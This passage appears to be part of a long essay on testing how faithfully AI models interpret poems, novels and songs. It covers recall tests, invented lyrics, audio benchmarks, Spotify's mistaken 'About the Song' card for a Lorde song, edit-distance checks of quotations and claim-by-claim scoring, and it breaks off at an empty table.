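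But some of the evidence doesn't depend on Callahan's judgement. All five chatbots accepted that the doctor's italicized words were speech but, despite the instruction, described Donna's as unspoken thoughts. This suits a story about a silenced ally better than the poem. They also said that the poem doesn't settle whether Carol could make her own medical decisions, but still called the doctor authoritarian and paternalistic. It is hard to see how they could know that without knowing whose decision it was.

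Callahan's explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to replace only the three words with neutral ones and see whether the political reading disappears. If the reading remained, the hospital setting or the second prompt's vagueness about blame might matter more than the words.

Agreement among the five chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of language models' weaknesses in Urdu, cites Jiang and colleagues' "Artificial Hivemind" research, which found that models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, even when no single answer is correct. That evidence comes from other tasks, but it suggests that five chatbots agreeing about a poem should count for much less than five people agreeing after reading it separately.

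### Separating reading from recall

One precaution is to use texts that no model can have seen, such as the unpublished stories in the Columbia study of summaries (Young, 2026, *Can AI Understand Literature?*). A model then has no commentary on the particular work to recall, but Callahan's poem suggests that it can still apply familiar readings of that type of work.

Researchers can also invent passages so that they know what there is to find. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) used language models to search Cormac McCarthy's novels for allusions to the King James Bible. Critics have written about McCarthy's use of the Bible for decades, so Cameron needed to know whether the models were finding allusions in the novels or repeating the critics.

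The test had 13 short passages. Three came from McCarthy's novels and contained allusions that critics had discussed, and another three contained apparent allusions that Cameron had not found in any criticism. A language model wrote the remaining seven in McCarthy's style minutes before the test. Cameron had it put a biblical echo in four of them and none in the other three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for allusions in each passage. The prompt did not name McCarthy.

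All three models identified the source of all four planted echoes. One passage drew on the verses in Matthew about falling sparrows and the numbered hairs of a person's head, but gave the numbered hairs to the sparrows. GPT-5 pointed out the switch. Of the nine answers about passages without an echo, one wrongly reported an echo, and GPT-5 had marked that answer as uncertain.

No critic had written about these passages, so the models could not have been repeating criticism of them. They had to recall the Bible, but also to detect its wording in unfamiliar prose. All three models identified the McCarthy-like style, which critics strongly associate with scripture. A model that relied on this familiar reading would have reported biblical allusions everywhere, so the lack of false alarms suggests that these models did not rely on it.

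The models did worst on an allusion in *The Road*, where the clocks stop at 1:17, which critics connect with Revelation 1:17. GPT-5 and Claude missed the connection, and Gemini mentioned it only tentatively. Cameron treats this failure as the strongest single piece of evidence against recall, because the allusion was the most widely discussed in the test. It is less convincing than the evidence from the planted echoes, which used recognizable biblical phrases rather than a number and may just have been easier to spot. The test was also small, with one answer per model for each passage, and explaining what an allusion does in a novel takes much more than finding it.

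Even so, Cameron's results make it hard to argue that models can only repeat what others have written. Models can find something specific in a passage when asked to. Callahan's request to the chatbots for comments was much vaguer, as most requests for an interpretation are, and a familiar reading is enough to satisfy a request like that.

Altering a famous passage makes the test harder, because the model is likely to recognize the work but the usual commentary no longer quite fits. LALA includes a passage by Immanuel Kant into which a contributor inserted the word "genome", coined more than a century after Kant's death. The ideal answer points out the anachronism, and the models earned 50% of the marks. The question has to give the model a chance to notice the change. One automatically reworded version added a question about Kant's idea of a natural purpose, which directs attention to the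 philosophy and away from the odd word.

### Interpreting Frost without the poem

The easiest way for an ordinary reader to check whether an interpretation depends on the text is to ask for it again in a new conversation, giving only the title and author. If a point appears in both answers, the model could make it without the text.

*NovelQA* (2024), which tests models on questions about whole novels, included a control in which the models answered without the novels. GPT-4 still answered 60.94% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Claude 2.1 answered 51.77%. When the models had to write their own answers, the figures fell to 34.30% and 22.36%. Guessing accounts for some of the multiple-choice scores, so the written answers are better evidence of remembered content. Both models are now old, and most of the questions had definite answers, unlike questions of interpretation.

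To apply the control to "The Road Not Taken", a reader could give the model the whole poem, ask what it means, and divide the answer into separate claims. The reader would then ask for an interpretation in ten new conversations, giving only the title and Robert Frost's name, with web search turned off. Repeating the request helps because the model's choice of words is partly random, so any single answer may omit a claim by chance. The reader would then count how many of the ten answers make each claim, ignoring differences in wording.

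The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method, and do not come from an experiment.

| Claim in the answer written with the poem | Title-only answers that make it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The speaker will misrepresent his choice later | 9 |
| The two roads were about equally worn | 8 |
| The sigh could be contented or regretful | 8 |
| Frost was teasing Edward Thomas | 7 |
| The title refers to the road he gave up | 7 |
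| The last stanza imagines a future retelling | 6 |
| He calls one road grassy, then takes it back | 2 |
| The first twelve lines are one long sentence | 0 |

Here six of the eight claims appear in at least half of the title-only answers, including the whole self-deception reading and its main evidence. Only the last two claims in the table seem to need the text, and both are about how the poem is written. If the same model interpreted an obscure poem and only one claim in eight appeared that often in title-only answers, the reader would have better reason to think the model had used the text.

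A high count doesn't prove that the model ignored the poem. The model may have worked out from the middle stanzas that the roads were equally worn, even though it could also have remembered this. It may also have memorized the text of a poem this famous, so its answer could rest on the poem's wording even when it is shown only the title.

A low count isn't conclusive either, because a line of the poem can prompt the model to recall commentary that the title alone did not. The claim about "grassy", for example, might come from an essay on that line. In the Persian tests, models that could rarely complete a couplet often identified the right ending when it was shown to them, so a model's output from a bare prompt doesn't show everything it has learned.

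The control is therefore most useful for choosing which claims to investigate. Here, the claim that the roads were equally worn is worth testing again with a rewritten poem in which one road is less worn.

For a new poem, the title and author may give the model almost no information, so a low count would be meaningless. A short description of the situation is a better control. With "The History", one could tell the chatbots only that a poem involves a doctor, a poor and unemployed lesbian patient and a woman close to her, and ask what it is probably about. If they described a callous doctor and a brave ally, they would have produced the political reading without seeing any of the poem.

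## Explanations of songs

People who ask a chatbot what a song means often type only the title and the singer's name. Such a prompt is a useful control when testing explanations of poems, but for a song it may be all the model gets. Without the lyrics in the prompt, the model has to base its answer on something else, such as lyrics it remembers or invents, or what other people have written about the song. Even a model that has the lyrics may not have the recording, and much of a song's meaning can depend on how it sounds.

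### Lyrics that the model makes up

If a model has neither a song's lyrics nor a way to look them up, it may still invent lines that look like lyrics. Its interpretation can then fit those lines perfectly but have nothing to do with the published lyrics, which are the source it should be faithful to.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English*, measured this with seven models that are now outdated: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They were studying copyright, so they asked for the lyrics of popular songs, not interpretations. For three models that often complied, they had GPT-4o compare the output with the real lyrics and estimate the percentage of sentences that were not in the song.

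| Model | English songs | French songs | Chinese songs | Korean songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 25 | 75 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 23 | 41 | 35 | 86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 | 76 | 89 | 79 |

These figures leave out refusals. They also overstate how often models invented lines outright, because GPT-4o sometimes counted a slightly altered line as false. But a small alteration can matter a great deal. One of the study's examples misquotes the opening of John Lennon's "Imagine" as "Imagine there's no hell" instead of "Imagine there's no heaven".

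A Korean example is even worse. The output repeats two lines that mean roughly "my love is silent, and I am lonely", and neither is in the original. The original's speaker has lost a loved one but turns the grief into hope and trusts that they will meet again. An interpretation of the invented lines would give a coherent account of loneliness but miss the turn from grief to hope.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly every request for lyrics, except when the researchers asked in Chinese for Korean songs. It then refused only 28% of the time, but its answers overlapped with the real lyrics barely more than its refusals did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was making up lyrics, and add that this isn't necessarily harmful for copyright, since invented lyrics copy nothing. But for a listener who wants an explanation, they are worse than a refusal, because a refusal makes it obvious that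 the words are missing.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that GEMA, a music rights society, brought against OpenAI. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court found that simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of lyrics almost word for word, with invented changes in some outputs. The case concerned nine songs, so it can't show how often this happens. The court dismissed GEMA's claim over ChatGPT crediting altered lyrics to the real songwriters, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

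According to Dalla Riva's *AI Companies Can't Stop Stealing Music*, Anthropic and OpenAI have since stopped their chatbots from returning lyrics to placate rights holders. A chatbot that won't print a lyric may still interpret it from memory, which leaves the listener with few quotations to check. The simplest remedy is to paste the lyrics into the prompt, so that the model and the listener work from the same words.

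### The words without the sound

A model that has a song's lyrics can interpret them faithfully in the same way as a poem, but the lyrics are only part of the song. Many people have taken Bruce Springsteen's "Born in the U.S.A." for a patriotic anthem, though its verses are a bitter account of a Vietnam veteran who comes home and can't find work. The lyrics are enough to support the bitter reading, but the mistake is partly due to the music, which sounds triumphant. If a model that has only the lyrics mentions the pounding drums, it is probably repeating commentary, because nothing in its input supports the remark, even if it is true.

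Models can also misjudge a song's emotions when they have only the words. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of emotion in lyrics. The models had particular trouble telling positive from negative feeling, which lyrics often express through metaphor or cultural references. They also agreed with each other more than with people, so for songs too, agreement between models is weak evidence that their interpretation is right.

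Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) presented BART-fusion, an early attempt to interpret songs from their sound as well as their lyrics, in *Interpreting Song Lyrics with an Audio-Informed Pre-trained Language Model*. One part of the system converts a 30-second clip into numbers that represent features of the sound, and a language model called BART converts the lyrics into numbers. In the last two of the six layers that process the lyrics, the system adds information from the audio to each token's numbers, giving more weight to the parts of the audio most relevant to that token. BART then writes an interpretation from the combined numbers.

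The researchers trained the system on comments from SongMeanings, a website where fans discuss lyrics, and scored it mainly by how many words and phrases its interpretations shared with the fans'. On their largest filtered dataset, adding audio raised the score for shared words from 44.8 to 46.7. In a second, more persuasive test, they used the system's interpretations to find which song a sentence from a fan's interpretation was about. Adding audio raised the result from 26.4% to 32.5%, on a measure that reaches 100% if the right song always comes first. This suggests the audio made the interpretations a little more specific to each song.

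BART-fusion's interpretation of Avril Lavigne's "Take Me Away" is unfaithful to the lyrics. According to the interpretation, a girl is in love with a guy and afraid of ruining their friendship, and in the second verse he tells her how he feels. The only speaker in that verse says that she feels alone and that nobody understands her. The interpretation ends with "I can totally relate to this song", an opinion that the system could only have learned from fans.

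Zhang and colleagues observe that BART-fusion, unlike BART without audio, mentions the song's mood at the end. The closest phrase in the output is "a very powerful song", which would suit almost any song on the website. The fan whose interpretation served as the reference also guessed at a secret crush. A high score would have shown that the output resembled a fan's interpretation, whether or not the fan was right.

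### What current models hear

Newer audio models can answer questions about a recording directly. Their interpretation is faithful to the recording if listeners can hear the voices, instruments and changes it mentions where it places them. Most tests cover these features rather than what a song means, so the evidence on interpretation is indirect.

*HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 320 multiple-choice questions that three experts in music theory wrote about recordings. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answered 64.3% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the music with silence, it still answered 47.0% correctly, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.9% to 39.8%.

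The wording of the questions partly explains how models can answer without hearing the music. One question asks for the name of "a very popular type of synthesizer sound", and a model can pick "supersaw" because the other options are basic waveforms. A model can similarly interpret a Frost poem from its title. This doesn't show that the models ignored the music when they had it, since their scores rose. Lyrics were the main subject of fewer than 3.5% of the questions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how words and music work together.

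*Don't CLAP* (2026) similarly tested how much hearing a piece of music helped an older model, Qwen2-Audio, choose the correct caption for it. The model's accuracy was 64.4% from the captions alone and 68.1% with the music. When the captions differed over which instrument had the leading role, the model was right with the music 86% of the time if it had guessed correctly without it, but only 42% of the time if it had guessed wrongly. For these questions, the music mostly strengthened the guess it would have made anyway. On questions about timbre, the quality of a sound, the model's first guess made little difference.

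Results for audio in general are no more reassuring. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* that eight models kept 60–72% of their scores on three benchmarks when they received no audio.

Free descriptions give models more room for error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models*, split descriptions into separate claims and classed each as contradicted by the evidence, compatible with it or impossible to determine. The last category is important because a human caption may not mention the tempo or the guitar. Software can check tempo and key reasonably well, but to check mood the researchers had to compare a model's claim with a human caption. They used a model judge for this, which agreed with experts 79.6% of the time. All nine models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, had trouble perceiving vocals, which is a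 serious weakness for explaining songs.

A model may describe a song correctly without relying on the audio. *Music Flamingo* (2025), which introduced a model for music, notes that leading models sometimes describe well-known tracks from what they learned from text. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MusTBench*, point out that a description such as "the track evolves with the entry of a guitar" is poor evidence that a model used the audio unless the model can also identify when the guitar enters.

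They therefore asked models for times. Gemini 3 Pro placed the first entry of an instrument or voice within three seconds 60.0% of the time, and its last appearance 44.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Audio 1.5 was that accurate 14.0% and 3.5% of the time. Models often gave round figures such as 120 seconds, and some gave times after the end of the track. They did worse at finding where a song is most or least intense, which an interpreter would need to know to say that it builds to a climax. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but the passages it marked overlapped with those the experts marked for only 29.2% of the total time marked by either.

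Special training can fix some of these errors. It raised the score of the Qwen model that had done best on HumMusQA from 3.5% to 65.0% on identifying when a sound last appears. Until such training is common, a listener can check an interpretation by asking the model when each musical detail occurs and playing the song at that point.

Giving the model both the lyrics and the recording may not solve the problem either. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) cites two studies in which audio models relied on text supplied with a recording even when the audio contradicted it. Those studies weren't about interpreting songs, but if the same thing happens with songs, a model could read Springsteen's verses correctly and still miss that the music conflicts with them.

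### Spotify's "About the Song"

Some explanations of songs summarize what others have written about them, without using the lyrics or the audio. In February 2026 Spotify launched a beta feature called "About the Song", which shows short AI-generated cards while a song plays. Spotify's *Introducing About the Song* says that the cards "explore the meaning behind the music" and that they summarize third-party sources. A card is therefore faithful to its sources if it accurately reports what the commentators wrote, even if they were wrong about the song.

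On July 16 the singer Lorde posted a screenshot of the card for "Current Affairs", a song from her 2025 album *Virgin*. According to the card, she strips to her underwear on tour while a dancer pours water over her stomach, which makes the song resemble "the shower scene she talks about on stage". Lorde replied that this was "not the song i did that in". She also objected that putting an AI-generated meaning beside a song "limits free interpretation", and asked Spotify to let artists opt out.

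MusicRadar's *Lorde slams Spotify's About the Song feature* quotes Spotify's first response, that the feature "presents cited information from third-party sources". In TechRadar's *Pop singer Lorde slammed Spotify’s AI ‘About the Song’ feature* (2026), a spokesperson added that when something is wrong, "we move fast to fix it". Spotify removed the disputed text, but Paste's *Lorde scolds Spotify over its new AI “About the Song” feature* (2026) notes that a different version still appeared under the song.

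The wrong song came from the review that the card cited, although news reports of the complaint left it unclear whether the review or the summary was mistaken. The review, The Music's *Live Review* (2026) of a February concert in Brisbane, describes the dancer pouring water during "Current Affairs" and quotes Lorde as saying during that song, "I thought of this song in the shower". Scenestr (2026) reviewed the same concert and places both the water and the remark in "GRWM", two songs later. Paste also names "GRWM". The mistake was easy to make, and ArtsHub's reviewer connected the water with both songs.

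The summary added some smaller errors of its own. It turned Lorde's remark about where she thought of the song into a "shower scene". It made the jeans coming off part of this performance, but the reviewer had mentioned that separately. It also described the staging as something Lorde does on the tour, when the review covered one night.

Correcting all of these errors would have made the card faithful to the review, but still false about "Current Affairs". Comparing the two reviews would have revealed the main mistake, but checking the card against its cited source would not. The card could truthfully have said, "A reviewer in Brisbane wrote that a dancer poured water during this song." Instead, it credited the review but presented the reviewer's account as fact.

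Even a correct account of the staging would not have explained what the song means. A review is good evidence about a performance if the reviewer remembers it correctly, and an interview is good evidence about what a songwriter intended. A fan's comment may contain a good close reading or a guess about the singer's love life. When a summary presents all of these as the meaning of a song, listeners can't tell what kind of evidence supports it.

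Lorde's point about free interpretation would apply to accurate cards as well. It is more convincing against an app that offers only one meaning while the song is playing than against explanations in general, since listeners have long had reviews and interviews, and Apple Music shows album notes written by its own editors. A card could answer much of this objection by giving two conflicting interpretations and naming who proposed each, though artists who want no card at all would still need a way to opt out.

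## Checking the quotations

The quotations are the easiest part of an interpretation to check, because a reader with the right text can search it for the quoted words without deciding what they mean. A computer can search a whole novel in moments. But a search shows only whether the words are there, and a model can quote a novel perfectly and still pick a sentence that is irrelevant to its argument.

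### Four kinds of error

A model may invent a quotation, alter a real one, attribute a real one to the wrong speaker or place, or cite a real one for a claim it doesn't support.

In *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature*, Poibeau (2024) asked ChatGPT for passages mentioning Greek myth from particular novels, without supplying the novels. It usually returned convincing passages that the novelist had never written. Google's NotebookLM, which works from texts that the user uploads, did better but also began inventing passages after several similar requests. Two months later it invented fewer, but it sometimes reported that a text had no relevant passages when there were some.

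Poibeau also came across altered quotations. When asked to label a passage by Marcel Proust, ChatGPT sometimes changed the name "Calypso" to "île de Calypso" (the island of Calypso), to match an earlier phrase. The change makes the sentence nonsensical, because Calypso has become merely a woman in it.

People often quote "Good fences make good neighbors" as Frost's own advice, but in "Mending Wall" the neighbor says it, and the poem's speaker doubts it. Working out who speaks each line of a novel is a research problem with its own datasets, such as the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, which *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) cites.

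Models also put quotations in the wrong place. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, Lin (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 extract facts from the 120 chapters of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, each with a supporting quotation and a chapter number. The prompt didn't include the number of the chapter the model was reading, and its sample answer contained the number 1. The model copied that number in 54 chapters, assigning 1,099 facts and their quotations to the wrong chapter. A program corrected all the wrong chapter numbers by searching the novel for the quoted words.

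The Othello question in *The LALA Benchmark* contains the remaining kind of error, because it pairs a genuine speech with a claim about jealousy that the speech doesn't support.

String matching, which compares sequences of characters or words, catches invented or altered quotations because their exact wording isn't in the text. It also catches a wrong chapter or line number if the program compares where it finds the words with the location the model gave. It can check the speaker only if the text labels its speakers, as a play does. It is no help with the Othello speech, because every quoted word is genuine.

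Studies of scholarly citation use the term "quotation error" more broadly. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean any inconsistency between cited information and its source.

### Searching for the words

A simple checking program has five steps.

1. Extract every span in quotation marks from the interpretation, along with any indented quotations. Set aside titles and very short spans, because finding a single common word in a novel proves almost nothing.
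2. Normalize the quotation and the text in the same way. Put both in lower case, treat all styles of quotation mark and dash alike, turn line breaks into spaces, and choose one spelling for words such as "traveled" and "travelled".
3. Search the text for the normalized quotation. If it is there, compare its location with the one in the interpretation.
4. If it isn't there, find the passage with the smallest edit distance from it.
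5. Compare the similarity of the two with a threshold. A score above the threshold suggests an altered quotation, and a score below it suggests an invention or a loose paraphrase.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. To compute it for words, the program fills in a grid. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the quotation and the first j words of the passage. The edges of the grid are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a sequence into nothing, or nothing into a sequence, takes one edit per word. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

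- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a word of the quotation;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a word of the passage;
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current words differ.

The last entry in the grid is the edit distance. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The same method works for characters.

Normalization can remove details that matter in a poem. Near the end of "The Road Not Taken", the speaker breaks off at "and I—" and starts the next line with "I" again. A program that ignores dashes and line breaks can't check a claim about that hesitation.

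Ellipses are also risky. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of quotations in medical answers, accepted a shortened quotation if it had at least two pieces of ten or more characters and those pieces appeared in the source in order. It ignored shorter pieces. That rule would accept "Then took the other ... the better claim" as a quotation from Frost, although the ellipsis removes "perhaps", the word that makes the speaker's claim about the road uncertain.

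The program also needs the right edition. Mary Shelley revised *Frankenstein* for publication in 1831, so an accurate quotation from one version can look altered when compared with the other.

### One word in seven

People often misquote Frost's line "I took the one less traveled by" as "I took the road less traveled by". The two versions differ in one of seven words, so the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/7, or about 86%. A program with a threshold of 85% would pass the misquotation.

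Counting characters gives the misquotation an even higher score. Turning "one" into "road" takes three edits, and the longer line has 32 characters including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 3/32, or about 91%.

Researchers have used thresholds this loose. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether models could choose the right quotation from a novel. On its character-based similarity measure, the threshold was 95 out of 100 for deciding whether an answer came from the novel and 90 for deciding whether it matched the right quotation. The Frost misquotation scores about 91, so it would fail the first check and pass the second. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) divided the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words across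 both, and set the threshold at 0.7. The two versions of Frost's line share six of eight distinct words, which gives 0.75, so the misquotation would pass.

The misquotation affects a close reading of the poem, though not what happens in it. The speaker is sorry that he can't take both roads and "be one traveler", and he "looked down one" before taking the other. A reader might find meaning in the return of "one" in the last stanza, which the misquotation removes. "The one" also refers back to the two roads, whereas "the road less traveled" can make sense on its own as a motto, which suits the popular reading.

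Some changes do more damage than the misquotation but score higher. The table compares the misquotation with a British spelling and with an invented error that reverses the poem's evidence about the roads.

| Version | Frost's word | Similarity by words | Similarity by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I took the one less **travelled** by | traveled | 86% | 97% |
| And both that morning **unequally** lay | equally | 83% | 94% |
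| I took the **road** less traveled by | one | 86% | 91% |

If we count changed words, the harmless spelling scores the same as the misquotation, so the text has to be normalized first. If we count changed characters, "unequally" scores higher than "road", although it would remove the best argument against the popular reading. Edit distance measures only how much of the wording has changed, and changing two letters can reverse the meaning of a line.

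A loose threshold is still useful for finding the passage that a model probably meant. The program can then show the reader both versions with the differences marked, and count the quotation as correct only if it matches exactly after normalization. Yeginbergen and colleagues used their loose threshold similarly, to replace each near-quotation with the closest wording in the source.

They also tried to prevent errors with software that, while the model was writing a quotation, allowed only tokens that continued the source's wording. This guarantees that the quotation appears in the source, but it may not be relevant. On biomedical questions, the excerpts overlapped poorly with the evidence experts had marked, scoring about 17 and 21 out of 100 for the two small models they tested.

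### How often models quote exactly

The best recent figures for exact quotation come from studies of veterinary and clinical texts in which the models were given the sources. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 veterinary questions, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support every claim with an excerpt and its line numbers. The excerpts averaged only 128 characters.

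The first column of figures below gives the percentage of excerpts that matched the cited lines exactly. The second also includes excerpts that differed only in formatting or in omissions marked with an ellipsis. The last two columns divide the rest.

| Model | Exact | Exact, or differing only in ellipses or formatting | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 98.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
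| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 93.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 91.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 62.1 | 23.4 | 14.5 |

For five of the six models, nearly all the mismatches were formatting differences, ellipses or paraphrases. Mistral Small 4, which is much smaller than most of the others, fabricated about one excerpt in seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the mismatches, including its own. The researchers checked 100 of its labels by hand and found 89 correct, so the smallest differences in the last column don't mean much.

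For a vet, a faithful paraphrase of an article about drug doses is almost as useful as an exact quotation. But the argument of a close reading depends on the wording, so a paraphrase in quotation marks is a misquotation. For poems, the first two columns are therefore the relevant ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar range in human medicine. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of clinical guidelines. Quotations were exact 100% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 99.5% for Claude Opus 5, and 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Normalizing the text and allowing ellipses raised Haiku's figure to 69.0%.

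How accurately a model quotes can also depend on the instructions and the source. In the clinical study, 94.3% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, compared with 80.2% in the veterinary one. Much of the difference comes from ellipses, which it used often in the veterinary answers and hardly at all in the clinical ones. Allowing ellipses raises its veterinary figure to 92.6%.

These rates may not carry over to literature. Guidelines and articles are plain prose, and the models were unlikely to have memorized popular misquotations of them. A model trained on thousands of copies of the misquotation "the road less traveled by" might repeat it even with Frost's poem in the prompt.

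Lin's results for the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* are closer to literary interpretation. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 104 questions about the novel, and Lin counted an answer as fully verbatim only if every quoted fragment of at least eight characters appeared in the relevant chapters. With those chapters in the prompt, 53 answers passed. Most of the failures mixed real wording with paraphrase. Because one unmatched fragment fails the whole answer, this test is stricter than checking excerpts one at a time, and the result isn't directly comparable with the model's 71.4% on veterinary articles.

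Without the chapters, no answer passed the quotation check, but a model judge still marked as correct 44.1% of the answers it managed to grade. A correct account of a plot is therefore no reason to trust the quotations in it.

Sample answers seem to help a great deal. Lin's prompt included two with verbatim quotations. In an earlier trial without them, only 5 of 46 answers passed, even with the chapters supplied. A reader who wants reliable quotations should therefore ask for exact words, supply the text and perhaps include a sample answer.

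### Choosing the right quotation

A quotation must match the source's wording and also support the claim it accompanies. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

Thai and Iyyer tested this choice on literature. They selected 292 excerpts about seven novels, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, from RELiC, a collection of about 78,000 excerpts from literary criticism that quote well-known works. Each model received a whole novel and a passage of criticism with one quotation missing. It had to find the quotation, which could be up to five consecutive sentences long. This tests whether a model can find evidence for a literary claim, though it differs from writing an interpretation because the critic has already made the argument.

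Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 64.7% correct across all 292 passages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored about 51%, and the best model with public weights, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29.1%. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

One of the paper's authors, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, attempted 40 of the passages and got 22 right (55.0%, though the paper's abstract gives 50%). Gemini got 25 of the same 40 right (62.5%). This is weak evidence that the model was better, because the gap is three answers and only one person was tested. Gemini took about 45 seconds per passage, while the human took 12 minutes.

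Memorization may have helped the models, since all seven novels and some of the criticism are famous. Thai and Iyyer flagged passages that GPT-4 could complete without the novel, but did not automatically remove them. Still, memorizing most of a novel is not enough to choose the right quotations reliably. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* and 94.3% of *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet that model chose the right quotation only 37.0% of the time across the seven novels.

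The models also did better when critics repeated words from the missing quotation, because they could search for those words. In 39 passages of close reading, where critics often did this, Gemini's score rose to about 80%. But a model writing its own interpretation doesn't have a critic's words to help it find the right quotation.

#### A melodramatic villain

In the hardest cases, matching the topic was not enough to identify the missing quotation. In one passage, a critic argues that Roger Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, is a stock villain who "had come there out of melodrama". The missing quotation begins "A writhing horror twisted itself across his features" and compares the expression to a snake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of Chillingworth's small build, odd clothes and uneven shoulders instead.

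The models' choice is understandable, because the critic has just mentioned Chillingworth's dress and stoop. The human reader considered the same description but rejected it because the snake passage was more melodramatic. Another clue in the criticism is that the quotation comes from the moment when Chillingworth recognizes Hester Prynne. In the passage the models chose, Hester is the one looking at him. String matching would have passed all three answers, since every word is Hawthorne's.

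#### A wrong answer that was reasonable

Some answers counted as wrong were good evidence. One critic discusses the trial of Justine in *Frankenstein*, where Elizabeth defends the accused servant but fails to persuade the court. Both Gemini and the human reader chose the sentence after her speech, in which the public turns on Justine and accuses her of "the blackest ingratitude". The critic discusses that accusation in the next sentences.

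But the critic had illustrated a remark about Victor Frankenstein's self-absorption by quoting him on the "scenes of evil and despair" that filled his imagination. Gemini received no credit for its quotation, although it fits the argument about the trial at least as well. The accuracy scores therefore understate how often the models and the human found a suitable quotation.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a related problem in questions about long documents, where the same evidence can appear in several places but the answer key lists only one. Agreement among many systems helped identify valid passages that the key had missed. In the Chillingworth case, however, three strong models agreed on the weaker passage, so agreement may not be a reliable check for literature.

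#### Long answers and added explanations

Every model tended to quote too much. Gemini's answers averaged 3.0 times the length of the critic's quotation and GPT-4.1's averaged 4.8 times, compared with 2.1 for the human. Quoting more can raise a score, because a longer extract is more likely to include the right sentence. But it makes an interpretation less useful, because a reader given a whole paragraph still has to work out which words matter.

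Thai and Iyyer ran the test with and without asking the models to explain their choice before quoting. Asking for an explanation made little difference to the strongest models. On all 292 passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 63.7% to 64.7% and o3's from 49.7% to 50.7%, while the older GPT-4o's fell from 27.4% to 24.3%. The largest change was Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 22.5% to 40.0% on the 40 passages that the human attempted, but it gained only 2.4 points on the full set.

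The scores don't establish Thai and Iyyer's suggestion that the explanations provide insight into how the models reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 already reason in text that the researchers couldn't see, and one would expect nearly equal scores whether or not the explanations match that reasoning.

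## Checking the claims an interpretation makes

An interpretation can quote a poem accurately and still make false claims about it. To find these, researchers usually split the interpretation into small claims and check each one against the source. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced a version of this method for biographies, which others have since adapted to stories and novels. The procedure has four steps.

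1. Split the answer into claims that each state one thing and make sense on their own.
2. Find the lines in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Label the claim "supported" if the lines entail it, "contradicted" if they rule it out, and "undetermined" if they do neither.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Min and colleagues used a single label for contradicted and undetermined claims. They split answers into individual facts because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography.

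Min and colleagues state that the score assumes people would agree on whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well, but "The Road Not Taken" meets none of them.

### Scoring a popular reading of Frost

Suppose a model explains the poem like this: "A walker reaches a fork in an autumn wood and is sorry that he can't take both roads. He looks down one and takes the other, a grassy road that far fewer people have used. He doubts that he will ever come back. One day he will say that his choice made all the difference, and his life will be better for it." This answer contains eight claims.

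| | Claim | Frost's words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
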